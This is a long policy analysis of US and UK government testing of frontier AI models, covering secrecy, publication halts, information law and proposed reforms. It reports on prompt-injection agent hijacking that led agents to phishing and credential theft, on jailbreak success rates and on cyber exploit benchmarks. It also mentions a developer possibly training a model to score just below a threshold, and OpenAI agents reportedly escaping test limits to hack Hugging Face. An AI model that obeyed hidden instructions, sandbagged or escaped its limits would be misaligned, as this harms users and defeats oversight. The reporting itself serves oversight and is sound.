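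The case for keeping the benchmark classified is reasonable. As with the UK institute's private tests, a developer that knew the questions could train its model for them, here to score just below the threshold. Publishing it could also show foreign intelligence services and criminals which abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and tests built on real software flaws could help attackers until the flaws were fixed.

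This case is much weaker for the rest of the framework. A thief would learn little from the deadline for a decision, the rules on deleting a model or the procedure for choosing partners. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. According to tportal, a White House official said that information does not have to be published just because it is unclassified, which suggests that at least part of the framework is unclassified.

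The Atlantic Council would let technical details of the tests stay classified but have the government publish the criteria that can lead to restrictions, including which abilities trigger a review and what separates a repairable flaw from a national emergency. Companies could then plan, and outsiders could judge whether officials had followed their own rules. It is difficult to describe a dangerous ability precisely enough to be useful without revealing how to stay just below the limit.

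In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They wrote that the government had a "fundamental responsibility" to share the parameters of its reviews, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) also argued that more public discussion would serve the administration's own aim of keeping the United States ahead of China.

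They also pointed out that Congress was considering AI legislation and needed to know what the executive branch was already doing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led the coalition with the Center for Democracy and Technology, had earlier compared the framework with banking rules. The group argued in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that banks' customers and outside auditors know what standards a bank must meet. The comparison fits the rules of a review better than its test questions, because publishing a bank's capital requirement does not create a security risk.

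The government has published other documents on the risks of advanced AI. One is the White House accord of 29 September, in which companies promised internal controls and outside audits, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten recommended practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. These include restricting an agent's network access and preparing ways to stop it quickly, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. Such advice is less sensitive than a cyber benchmark, but it shows that the NSA and CISA can publish useful guidance on dangerous models with NIST. They could publish the framework's procedures in the same way and leave the tests in a classified annex.

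## The halt to US public reports and the center's move towards the White House

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the US center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The halt had a limited effect on what the public could read. The center had published reports on Chinese models since its renaming in June 2025, but it appears not to have published one devoted to an American developer's model since the o1 report of December 2024. It released two more assessments of Chinese models in July, after the reported instruction. Over the same months the center lost two directors, and White House officials gained more control over its work.

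### What the center published

The center has different instructions for American and Chinese models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told it to evaluate "U.S. and adversary AI systems", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. The following month, America's AI Action Plan directed it to publish its evaluations of frontier models from China, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST mentions no such instruction for American models.

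| Published | Models assessed | Tests | Overall finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 capability benchmarks and a censorship test | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 capability benchmarks | About eight months behind the US frontier |
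| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 9 capability benchmarks, plus tests of safeguards and agent security | Similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 |
| 23 July 2026, with the UK institute | Kimi K3 | An exploit benchmark and a cyber range | Well below the best US models in cyber tests |

All these models are open-weight, so the center could download them and run them on its own servers without asking the developers. Kimi K3 was a partial exception, because the two institutes tested it before its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights.

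In the first evaluation, the center applied a common jailbreak to openly malicious requests. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. The center also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details.

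In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI (2025) asked politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how often the answers followed Chinese Communist Party talking points. The model followed about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93% against 92%) but much lower on Cybench (40% against 74%), the public set of hacking challenges the center had used in 2024.

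The later reports combine many such scores into a single measure of ability. The center borrowed the method, item response theory, from school testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who have answered questions of differing difficulty. It gives each model an ability level, θ, and each task a difficulty level, δ. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

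P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The center estimates the ability and difficulty levels that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points on that scale and gave 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison.

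The center then asked when American models had reached the Chinese model's level. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. This comparison makes a wide range of results easy to grasp, but it hides large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or more on all three mathematics tests and was close to GPT-5.5 on each. On difficult hacking challenges, it scored 32%, which the center estimated from a subset of the challenges, while GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

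The same report shows why an outside check is useful. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with American models that were two months old. The center estimated the gap at eight months. It had chosen its nine tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, welcomed the first report as proof that "American AI dominates". Some later findings were favorable to Chinese models, which is evidence that the center does not design its tests to please him. In 2025 the center found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

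### American results as a yardstick

The center still published some results for American models because it needed them for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%.

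For these capability tests, the center ran the American models with outer safeguards such as filters switched off. The public versions have those filters on, so the center presumably needed the companies' help. The published report therefore included some results that depended on privileged access, although its title mentions only a Chinese model. CAISI also compared safeguards, using the publicly sold versions of the American models. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

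These comparisons still give much less information about the American models than about the Chinese ones. The center compared DeepSeek's and Z.ai's claims about their own models with its results and published the differences. It does not appear to have done this for any American developer, although OpenAI and Anthropic also choose which benchmarks to include in their launch announcements. Readers also cannot learn from a few reference scores what the center found in its pre-release tests.

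The center reported openly on foreign models and published some scores for American ones, but it probably kept most of its evaluations of its US partners' models private.

There are reasons for this difference other than politics. The center depends on American companies for access to their unreleased models, and its agreements with them may restrict what it publishes. It has no such relationship with DeepSeek to protect. Publishing a weakness in an open-weight model would also reveal little to attackers, who can download the model and look for themselves. But the Action Plan's instruction reinforced the difference.

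### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became the center's director and lost the job within days. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, while the Associated Press reports that he was fired. Both report the removal as fact without naming a source.

The reason for his removal is less certain. Some officials, whom the Journal does not name, felt that it came from the administration's feud with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the center tests. The government could have had a sounder reason, since a director who had just left Anthropic would have been responsible for testing both his former employer and its competitors. Neither outlet reports that the White House gave this or any other explanation.

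Chris Fall took over the same month. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he got the job. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reported that on 20 July a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed he had resigned. The department gave no reason, and Reuters could not immediately reach Fall.

A department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). This is a more ordinary explanation than that of Reuters, which presented his departure as another shake-up in Trump's AI policy. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and had reportedly spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post.

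He was still acting head when AP reported on the center on 8 November. A temporary leader who also runs a large agency has less time for the center and probably less standing to resist White House instructions.

### The instruction to stop

The Journal published its report the week after Trump signed the executive order on AI testing. Its sources, "people familiar with the matter", said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order.

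White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the newspaper that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing "excellent work". She neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in the remarks the Journal quoted, and no written version of it seems to have become public.

Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to assign to a new group work that the center was already doing. A more charitable reading is that the administration wanted to avoid publishing results on cyber abilities just before it decided which of them to classify.

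The July reports fit that reading poorly. The GLM-5.2 assessment, which contains detailed cyber scores for three American models, is dated 8 July but includes Z.ai's stock-market value on 17 July. The center must therefore have finished it on 17 July or later, well after the reported instruction. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July.

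The two institutes found that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It did not gain full control of the target software on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the American models did so on 20 on average. The institutes give the American results as averages for an unnamed group, without explaining why, so readers cannot tell how each company's model performed. The UK institute had already published results on "The Last Ones" for named models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

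The July reports show that the halt was narrower than AP suggested when it said the center "has stopped publishing its research". The instruction, as the Journal describes it, makes no exception for foreign models. The center may have had permission to keep publishing about Chinese models, as the Action Plan requires, or the White House may have approved each report separately.

The original reason for the pause also weakened over the summer. The administration finished its testing framework by 3 August, but the center does not seem to have published an assessment of any model since July. On 16 August, the Kimi K3 assessment was the center's newest publication on NIST's list for the topic.

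According to AP, Congress began asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. AP does not identify the members who asked or describe a reply. No letter or answer appears to be public, so this account relies on one sentence in AP's report.

Some of the center's research reached the public through a company instead. In late October, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the center. The questions have both legitimate and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that they answered about half the questions correctly, and that the best model answered roughly 67% correctly. Even when models recognised that a question could serve a harmful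 purpose, they usually answered it.

This is useful public information about a serious risk, and it shows that the center's joint research continued. But the announcement and the figures came from Scale, not from the center.

Meanwhile, the UK institute continued to publish reports on American models. By the end of the year, the only account of GPT-6 Astra published by a government was the UK's.

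### OpenAI's case for a stronger center

In early June, OpenAI published a policy blueprint calling for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. It was also one of several companies that had spoken to administration officials about preserving the center's role, according to the Journal's sources.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave reporters two reasons. The center could do sophisticated testing, he said, and it already had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI had good grounds for the first claim, because the center had found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The existing relationship is also useful in practice, because OpenAI had worked with the center since 2024 and had agreed terms with it, whereas a new tester would need new procedures for confidentiality and for handling unreleased models.

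A civilian tester has another advantage for companies, which Lehane did not mention in the remarks the Journal reports. The center can share its findings with the public and researchers, and analysts told the newspaper that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. A favourable result helps a company more if customers can read it than if it is classified. Microsoft similarly expects the work under its own agreements with the two institutes to help "build public trust and confidence in advanced AI systems".

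Companies also had reason to fear the alternative. AI analysts told the Journal that national security officials might judge a model too risky and slow its release. Later that month, OpenAI had to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

OpenAI's support was therefore partly self-interested, since the tester it favoured could not stop it from releasing a model. The proposal could still be good, because a better-funded center could test more models and employ people who understand them well enough to challenge the company's account. But more money would not by itself produce more public reports, and a company can sincerely support a capable tester while preferring to keep the tester's findings private.

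Some people in the administration disliked strong testing. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar, warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment and innovation regardless of who ran it. A year earlier, Serena Oduro (2025) of the research group Data & Society had argued in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* that the center's new role as industry's main contact in government departed from its original mission of working with universities and civil society as well as companies. On her view, the companies' enthusiasm for the center is a reason for caution.

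### Who directs the center

White House influence over the center may have begun before the executive order. In October an unnamed senior Commerce Department official told the news site The Information that six months earlier, or around April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the center. Kratsios heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA on 12 October, the administration also planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to the two men.

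The information about the transfer came from a White House official, also unnamed, who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Each side's account suits its own interests, since Lutnick shared control willingly in the Commerce Department's version and his department was the obstacle in the White House's. Reuters could not immediately reach either side for comment.

On 8 November AP reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the discussions and wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. AP did not name the office, so this may be part of the transfer reported in October or a separate arrangement. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center.

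The table separates what officials have confirmed from what depends on people the outlets do not name.

| Event in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|
| April: White House removes the new director | Two outlets, no source named; motive from unnamed officials |
| About April: Lutnick invites White House officials to co-manage the center | One unnamed Commerce official |
| June: instruction to stop publishing | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
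| July: Fall resigns and Raman becomes acting head | Commerce Department spokesperson |
| August: Congress asks about the halt | AP, with no member or letter named |
| October: plan to move three officials | One unnamed White House official |
| November: staff report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

The accounts come from several outlets and support the same conclusion, which makes them more believable together than alone. However, the government has confirmed only one of the reported events on the record, the change of director in July. The center formally remained part of the Commerce Department, and no later report appears to describe a permanent director or a return to regular publication.

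### Muted findings or more influence

Critics of the new arrangement told AP that the White House might politicise decisions on matters such as cyber security and biological weapons. They feared that officials could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". None of the accounts describes a case in which the White House changed a finding.

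The offices of Cairncross and Kratsios, who are reportedly in charge of the center, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and Cairncross's office later asked American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute. If the center's staff report to the officials who make such requests, they may feel pressure to produce findings that justify a decision already made. They could equally feel pressure to play down a danger in a model the administration wants on the market.

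Others expected the move to give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because the center's evaluation of Mythos seems to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to restrict the model in June, and decision-makers might at least listen to testers who work beside them. The center also needed an ally, since the national security memorandum that the White House published in early June names security officials in its section on AI threats but not the center. By October the center had a role in the framework for testing models before release, according to the Reuters summary in CNA. AP reported no increase in its budget.

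The center never had the independence of a court. Lutnick set its priorities and used its first DeepSeek report to promote American products, and no law protected its staff or its right to publish. Moving control to the White House replaces one group of political officials with another. The informality of the arrangement is a separate problem. If nobody has written down who instructs the center, Congress will find it harder to establish who was responsible for a report not being published.

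Keeping such work inside NIST did not guarantee publication either. In October 2024 the agency helped run a two-day exercise, separate from the center's own programme, at a computer security conference in Virginia. Researchers taking part found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. NIST completed a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but never published it, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025). It was reportedly one of several NIST documents on AI held back in case they conflicted with the new administration's policies. One anonymous participant thought politics had played a part.

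In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objected to such appointments, telling AP that the government was treating model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy and sidelining consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The White House told AP that Trump had also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science and technology advisers, which includes Sacks.

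## Who can demand answers: information law, legislatures, auditors and proposed reforms

People outside a testing arrangement can try to learn its terms and results through information law, a legislature or an auditor. None of these routes appears to have produced the text of an agreement under which a developer supplies unreleased models. Parliament has achieved the most so far. In the autumn of 2026 a House of Commons committee publicly questioned four developers and then proposed a law that would give the government a right to test their models.

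### The Freedom of Information Act in the United States

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It applies to NIST, and therefore to the center, but not to the developers. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then ask a federal court to review the decision. Four of the Act's nine exemptions matter most for testing agreements:

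- Exemption 1 protects properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret.
- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else.
- Exemption 5 protects certain internal documents, including the advice officials give before the government makes a decision.

In 2019, the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* made it easier for companies to keep the information they give the government from being disclosed. Many courts had previously asked whether disclosure would cause a company substantial competitive harm. Since the decision, commercial information can count as confidential if its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement would supply that assurance.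 Agencies also normally tell a company when someone requests its information, so the company can object before anything is released.

FOIA requires an agency to release any part of an agreement that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. NIST could perhaps redact the design of a filter and still release the clauses on how long the agreement lasts and who approves publication. Exemption 4 is also a poor fit for the center's own test scores, because the government produced them, although a company could argue that they reveal its confidential information.

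The rules are stricter for a CRADA. Federal law bars a laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information obtained from its partner under the agreement. The laboratory may also withhold the results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company produced them. Test results could therefore stay secret until long after the company had replaced the model. NIST has not said whether its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are CRADAs, so outsiders cannot tell whether these rules apply.

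Public access also depends on which agency holds a record. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its activities even when that information is unclassified. The June 2026 executive order gave the NSA a leading role in testing, which moved part of the work to an agency that can refuse requests more easily than NIST can. FOIA covers some White House offices but not the president's closest advisers. If White House officials direct the center informally, someone who files a request with NIST may find no record of their instructions.

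The August 2026 testing framework may be easier to obtain than the agreements. An agency that receives a FOIA request for the framework can refuse only if an exemption applies, even if White House officials choose not to publish it. Officials would also struggle to describe the framework as preliminary advice, because they have finished it and told companies about it.

### What NIST told a reporter

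After NIST announced its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, a spokesperson told the federal technology news site Nextgov/FCW that the agency was not sharing the documents because of "commercial sensitivities" (*OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024).

This was a reply to a press enquiry, so NIST did not have to cite an exemption, identify the sensitive passages or release the rest. A FOIA request would have required NIST to do all three, and a court could have examined its reasons. No such request seems to have led to a public release.

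The UK government published its memoranda with both companies in 2025, with no obvious harm to either. Those texts contain very little about testing, and NIST's agreements may contain more information that a competitor could use. Even so, "commercial sensitivities" hardly explains why the public can't know when an agreement ends.

### Questions from Congress

Congress has stronger rights to information than the public does. FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and a committee can subpoena an official or a company. But the majority party usually controls subpoenas, and the president's party held both chambers in 2026. Members of Congress asked in August why the center had stopped publishing its assessments, and there seems to have been no public answer.

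The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The new majority can call its own witnesses from January 2027. Wiblin wants AI company staff to say under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have run safety tests "with results so embarrassing that they didn't publish them".

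Committees could ask the center's staff similar questions, such as who told the center to stop publishing and how many finished assessments it holds. Witnesses may insist on a closed session for anything classified, which would give members of Congress the answer but keep it from the public.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, can also examine agency records. It could compare the models the center requested with those it received. The office does not appear to have published a review of the testing agreements.

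### The Freedom of Information Act in the UK

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to the institute because the institute is part of a government department. Parliament exempted ARIA, the public research funder, from the Act but made no such exception for the institute. These are the exemptions a department would be most likely to use:

| Section | What it protects | Does the Act require a public interest test? |
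|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about the security and intelligence bodies | No |
| 24 | National security | Yes |
| 41 | Information that someone else supplied in confidence | No |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |

Under a public interest test, the department must release the information unless the case for secrecy outweighs the case for disclosure. Exemption 4 of the American law has no such test, so American requesters cannot use the public interest to argue for disclosure, as British requesters can.

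Section 41 suits the documents a developer gives the institute about its safeguards, but it is a weaker basis for withholding a signed agreement, because the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, does not generally treat a contract as information one party obtained from the other. To withhold the agreement, the department would probably have to rely on section 43 and weigh the public interest.

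The Section 23 exemption, which has no public interest test, covers GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the National Cyber Security Centre. As the institute works more with that centre, more of the institute's records may become exempt.

A requester can challenge a refusal before the Commissioner and then a tribunal, but this can take so long that the developer has already replaced the model. No decision ordering the release of a testing agreement appears to be public.

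MPs can get a quicker reply by sending ministers written questions, but ministers have more freedom over what to disclose. In January 2026, an MP asked which companies had given the institute early access. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied within two weeks but refused to name them, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament. He added that the institute aimed to publish results where these sensitivities allowed.

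Later that year the government named tested models when it had good news. In September it confirmed that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The companies may have agreed to these disclosures, but the announcements show that a tested model's name is not always too sensitive to publish.

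### An inquiry from question to answer

On 9 September 2026 Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked at Prime Minister's Questions about the report that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. In the reply as LBC quotes it, Burnham did not address whether Anthropic had withheld the model.

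Parliament got a clearer answer from Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, in his letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. De Zoete confirmed that the institute had not received the model and wrote that it "maintains long-standing arrangements" to test models from the major developers, ITPro reported. His answer did not settle whether any of those arrangements required Anthropic to supply the model.

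Byrne's committee, which was already examining the government's economic strategy for AI, invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a hearing on 13 October and asked them for written answers beforehand. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that MPs planned to examine whether companies should have to submit models to independent testing before release, and whether the four companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents.

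All four sent executives. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told the committee that the company had abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered this as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, but it also shows that OpenAI made the decision itself, by its own standard.

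The committee also obtained a conditional promise. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish account of the hearing, reports that MPs asked what the companies would do if the institute or the intelligence services warned them about a model. Duff Gordon said OpenAI could pause the model's training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if it received convincing evidence of danger. Both added that their companies do not always control a model that another company hosts.

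MPs can quote this promise if either company later ignores a warning. It goes further than anything in the published memoranda, but the companies would still judge whether the evidence was convincing.

The committee published its report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, in November. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, and that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. By convention, the government responds to such a report within about two months.

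Select committees can ask for witnesses and documents, but they have few practical ways to punish a refusal and can't compel someone who stays abroad. They also depend on ministers to reply. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules applied to reporting AI incidents. Her letter, published by the House of Commons, followed an attack in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

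A hearing can also lead the government to release a document. On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the select committees, about the institute's letter to the prime minister on the growing risks of AI. His office published the letter that afternoon, and the public would otherwise have had no way of knowing what it said. The institute warned in the letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

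### The National Audit Office

The National Audit Office audits departments for Parliament and can examine whether they spend money economically, efficiently and effectively. It has a legal right to the departmental documents it needs for this, so its auditors could read the institute's testing agreements without asking the developers. They could also report how many models the institute requested, how many it received and how long before release it received them.

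The office can't question the merits of a policy, so it could measure the results of relying on voluntary access but not recommend that Parliament end voluntary access. It has a right to see the government's papers but not the company's, and it would have to consider confidentiality before publishing. It does not appear to have published a study of the institute, although £60 million a year is a lot to spend on tests that need developers' consent.

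### Proposals in the United States

The House Science Committee's draft bill of June 2026 would establish the US center in law, making it harder for an administration to close the center or change its purpose without Congress. But a legal basis alone doesn't oblige companies to supply models or the center to publish results. Congress would have to write both duties into the law, along with a budget large enough to carry them out.

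Representative Ted Lieu's bill focuses on AI incidents and failures. Companies would have to report them to the government and set up a formal procedure for responding, with measures ranging from a slowdown to a complete shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Lieu called it awkward that the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

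Such reports would give the government information that pre-release tests cannot provide, because some failures appear only in use. The public would benefit only if the government published them. A separate bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer would make NSA reviews compulsory. That would strengthen the government's access to models, but it would also leave more findings with an agency that has broad rights to keep them secret.

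Fist, Khan and colleagues propose more modest changes in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would give the government and the public a clearer view of how companies use AI to automate their own research, and improve the government's ability to understand it. They want to avoid a new regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. The disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 make this concern reasonable, but disclosure alone would not give testers a right to check what a company discloses.

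The president can also veto any bill that restricts developers. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Wiblin's count, Democrats would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

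Wiblin therefore suggests adding money for the center to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection might also attract enough Republican support. Extra money could help the center test more models, but companies would still have the right to refuse.

### Proposals in the UK

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models, but the party had not introduced a bill by December 2025, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The opinion article proposed making the institute the regulator.

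In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Several bodies now share responsibility for AI, so a single regulator would give the public and Parliament one body to question. The proposal is much broader than frontier testing, and its effect on access to unreleased models would depend on the powers in the bill.

Byrne's committee made a more specific proposal in November, calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent verification of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

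People disagree about whether the tester should also be the regulator. A single body could act on its own findings without persuading anyone else. But companies may share less with a tester that can ban their product. The institute also helps developers improve their safeguards, so as a regulator it might judge work it had advised on. The committee's separation of the two roles avoids this, provided the regulator can see the institute's full results.

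The government has so far preferred cooperation. On 12 October the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which covers the practices it considers most urgent and how it will develop them with industry. The institute has no power to make them compulsory. Outsiders could still compare a company's conduct with published practices, if the company disclosed enough.

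The same day, Narayan announced that the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the identification and reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and to ensure that serious incidents can be properly reviewed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* notes that the effect of compulsory reporting will depend on which organisations it covers and what counts as "frontier".

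In the table, "findings" means what the government or the public would learn, and "scrutiny" means who could check it.

| Proposal | Access to models | Findings | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Science Committee draft, US | A permanent tester, but no automatic right to models | Depends on any duty to publish | Congress could hold the center to its statute |
| Lieu's bill, US | No known change | Incident reports to the government | By government, and by the public only if it publishes them |
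| Joint Committee on Human Rights, UK | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill | A single regulator to question |
| *Guardrails for Growth*, UK | Legal powers to obtain models | Independent checks of safety claims | A regulator separate from the institute |
| Best practice, UK | Still voluntary | No duty to publish results | Outsiders could compare companies with a published standard |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill amendments, UK | No announced change | Reports of incidents and near misses | Review of serious incidents |

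Unlike an equivalent American law, a British law requiring tests before a company offers a model to British users would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic supplied only to American organisations. A company could also delay its British launch to avoid the tests, or face a British demand for a model that the White House had asked it to withhold. Narayan acknowledged in October that a country that relies on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

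Burnham hopes to deal with this through an international compact, which he wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027. One of his four proposed guardrails is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In the meantime, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

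### Private auditors and hosted evaluators

The Trump administration prefers that companies arrange their own checks. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

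Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing". By 8 November his administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. If an auditor found that a company had broken the accord, it isn't clear whom the auditor would tell.

The federal agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA have since also recommended independent external auditors as one way to prepare for a loss of control over AI agents, in incident guidance published on 16 October, according to the National Law Review. The guidance also advises companies to start or resume risky work only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment. It is voluntary, so a company's leaders still make the final decision.

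Some developers have promised more than an annual audit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 12 September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators within the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match this.

An evaluator inside a company could see much that the government institutes miss. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that a model can cause harm before its public release, through misuse by staff, theft, or its own actions. A government tester who gets a nearly finished model for a few weeks has little chance of detecting these problems. An inside evaluator could also read internal records and watch how the company responds to a bad test result.

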